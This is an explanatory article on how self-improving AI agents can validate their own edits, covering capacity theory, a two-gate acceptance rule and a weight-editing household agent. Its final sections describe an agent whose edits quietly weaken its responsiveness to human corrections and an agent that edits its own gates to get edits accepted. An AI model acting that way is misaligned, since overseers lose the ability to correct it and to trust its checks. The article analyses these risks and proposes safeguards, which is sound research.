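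The theorem depends on a measure of how flexible a set of rules is, called its *capacity*. A standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Polynomials of degree 19 can therefore match any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the polynomial will label the next one correctly. An agent that keeps raising the degree to improve its score can eventually fit all its data this way without getting better at predicting new points.

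The theorem concerns the union of all the sets of rules that the agent's way of choosing edits could ever lead it to. The agent can learn reliably if and only if this union has finite VC dimension. "Reliably" means that for any level of accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to bring the agent's error close to that of the best rule in the union, wherever the examples come from. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is some source of data on which the agent is likely to do badly.

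Keeping each version of the agent simple isn't enough, because the set of all rules it can reach by editing itself may still have infinite capacity. A program that contains a single labelling rule has a VC dimension of 0, because it can't label even one point in both ways. But if it can edit itself into a program with any other rule, the combined set contains every rule. Edits that change only how the agent searches for a good rule don't change this set, so they can't make a finite capacity infinite or an infinite one finite.

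The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source. A household robot whose edits to itself affect which rooms it enters would break that assumption. The guarantee is also worst-case, so an agent with unlimited capacity may still learn well from the data it encounters.

### Two gates for an edit

The same paper proposes a *Two-Gate* rule for accepting edits. The agent learns from one set of examples and keeps a separate set for checking. It accepts an edit only if the edit passes two tests:

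- On the checking examples, the new version's error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which the measured error could plausibly differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The new set of rules lies inside a larger set that the designers fixed in advance and whose capacity has a known limit.

For example, suppose ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01, so an edit must lower the measured error by at least 0.07. If the measured error falls from 0.20 to 0.13, the old version's true error is at least 0.17 and the new version's is at most 0.16. The edit therefore lowers the true error by at least 0.01.

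Because the capacity limit applies to the whole set of permitted rules, the same ε holds for all of them at once. The agent can therefore reuse the same checking examples for any number of edits, as long as nobody has adjusted the limit or the margins to suit those examples. However, the agent rejects many small but real improvements, and halving ε takes about four times as many checking examples.

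The rule also limits how many edits the agent can make. If its true error starts at 0.20 and the best permitted rule has an error of 0.05, it can accept at most 15 edits that each lower the error by 0.01.

An edit can also raise an agent's score on the tasks it used to fail while making it worse at others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that keep the same language model but rewrite the prompts, code and tools around it. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves its tools and ways of working by examining tasks it failed. It has made large gains, but such gains don't show that an agent is still as good at the tasks it used to complete.

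Their own validation rule, which they also call Two-Gate, requires a large enough gain on failed tasks and a small enough change on the others. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.125. This adds 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 to its overall average. If its reward on the remaining 60% changes by no more than 0.03 on average, that change can lower the overall average by at most 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. The overall gain is at least 0.032, before allowing for measurement error.

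This rule stops working when the agent is already very good. An agent that fails only 2% of its tasks can't pass once its average reward is above about 0.97, even with perfect measurements, because no possible gain could cover the losses the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each edit's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted ones, lets the agent improve further. But the remaining gains shrink, so confirming them takes more and more testing.

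### A household agent that edits its own weights

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that edits the numbers, or weights, in its own neural network. The model has 27 billion weights and does household tasks in a text-based simulated home. Between "days" of work, it has a "night" to examine its record and try to improve itself.

One night, the agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps had ended without any action because it had reasoned until it reached the reply length limit. It traced the habit to a pattern in its internal activity and wrote a few lines of code that changed one block of its weights. It then ran 13 tests comparing the edited version with the unchanged one on the same practice tasks.

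An edit also had to pass a final check on practice tasks that the agent hadn't seen that night. On 256 of these tasks, this edit reduced the share of wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points, so the agent kept it. Fan and colleagues then measured both versions over thousands of new episodes. With the edit, the agent completed 45.2% of them instead of 41.6%, and wasted 39.5% of its steps instead of 45.9%.

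This was the only edit the agent kept in four nights. On another night, its own small tests showed a rise in completed tasks, but the reserved tasks didn't confirm it, so the agent withdrew the edit.

Small tests can mislead an agent that tries many edits. If it tests 13 useless edits, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one will look good is about 49%. If the agent then picks the edit with the best result and tests it once on new tasks, the chance of a lucky pass falls back to 5%.

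Smaller models in the same family did worse. The one with 4 billion weights ran tests but found no edit that helped. The one with 9 billion edited itself without testing, and its edit failed the final check.

### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a test is evidence about how well the edited agent performs, on average, on tasks like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about which edits the agent will choose next. A Gödel machine's proof has to cover those later edits, but a test covers them only if it includes choosing edits.

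The household agent uses the same weights to choose its actions during the day and to diagnose its faults and write its edits at night. The final check measured its housework but not its judgement about edits. The agent kept its only edit on the second night, so the only evidence of how the edited agent edits itself comes from the last two nights. It kept no new edits on either night, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

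An edit can also improve an agent but leave it unable to improve further. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a first edit succeeds, but the improved agent then has no chance of producing another qualifying edit. Testing the first edit more thoroughly on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this problem.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* examines a different hidden loss, a decline in people's ability to correct the agent. It describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If each edit halves the weight the learner gives to corrections without changing its task performance, then after ten edits a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect, and tests of task performance don't reveal the loss.

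The paper recommends testing for this directly by giving the agent a small batch of corrections after an edit and measuring how much its behaviour changes. This test still relies on a limited sample, but it measures how the agent will learn as well as how it acts now. The paper also suggests reserving part of the agent's capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary improvements can't use it up.

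An agent can also edit the tests themselves. If the capacity gate blocks an edit that would benefit the agent, the agent has a reason to weaken the gate, and the Two-Gate guarantee holds only while both gates stay in place. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* suggests making the gates impossible to change, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the same capacity limit. If the agent may edit its gates, something must also check those edits, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved that problem.
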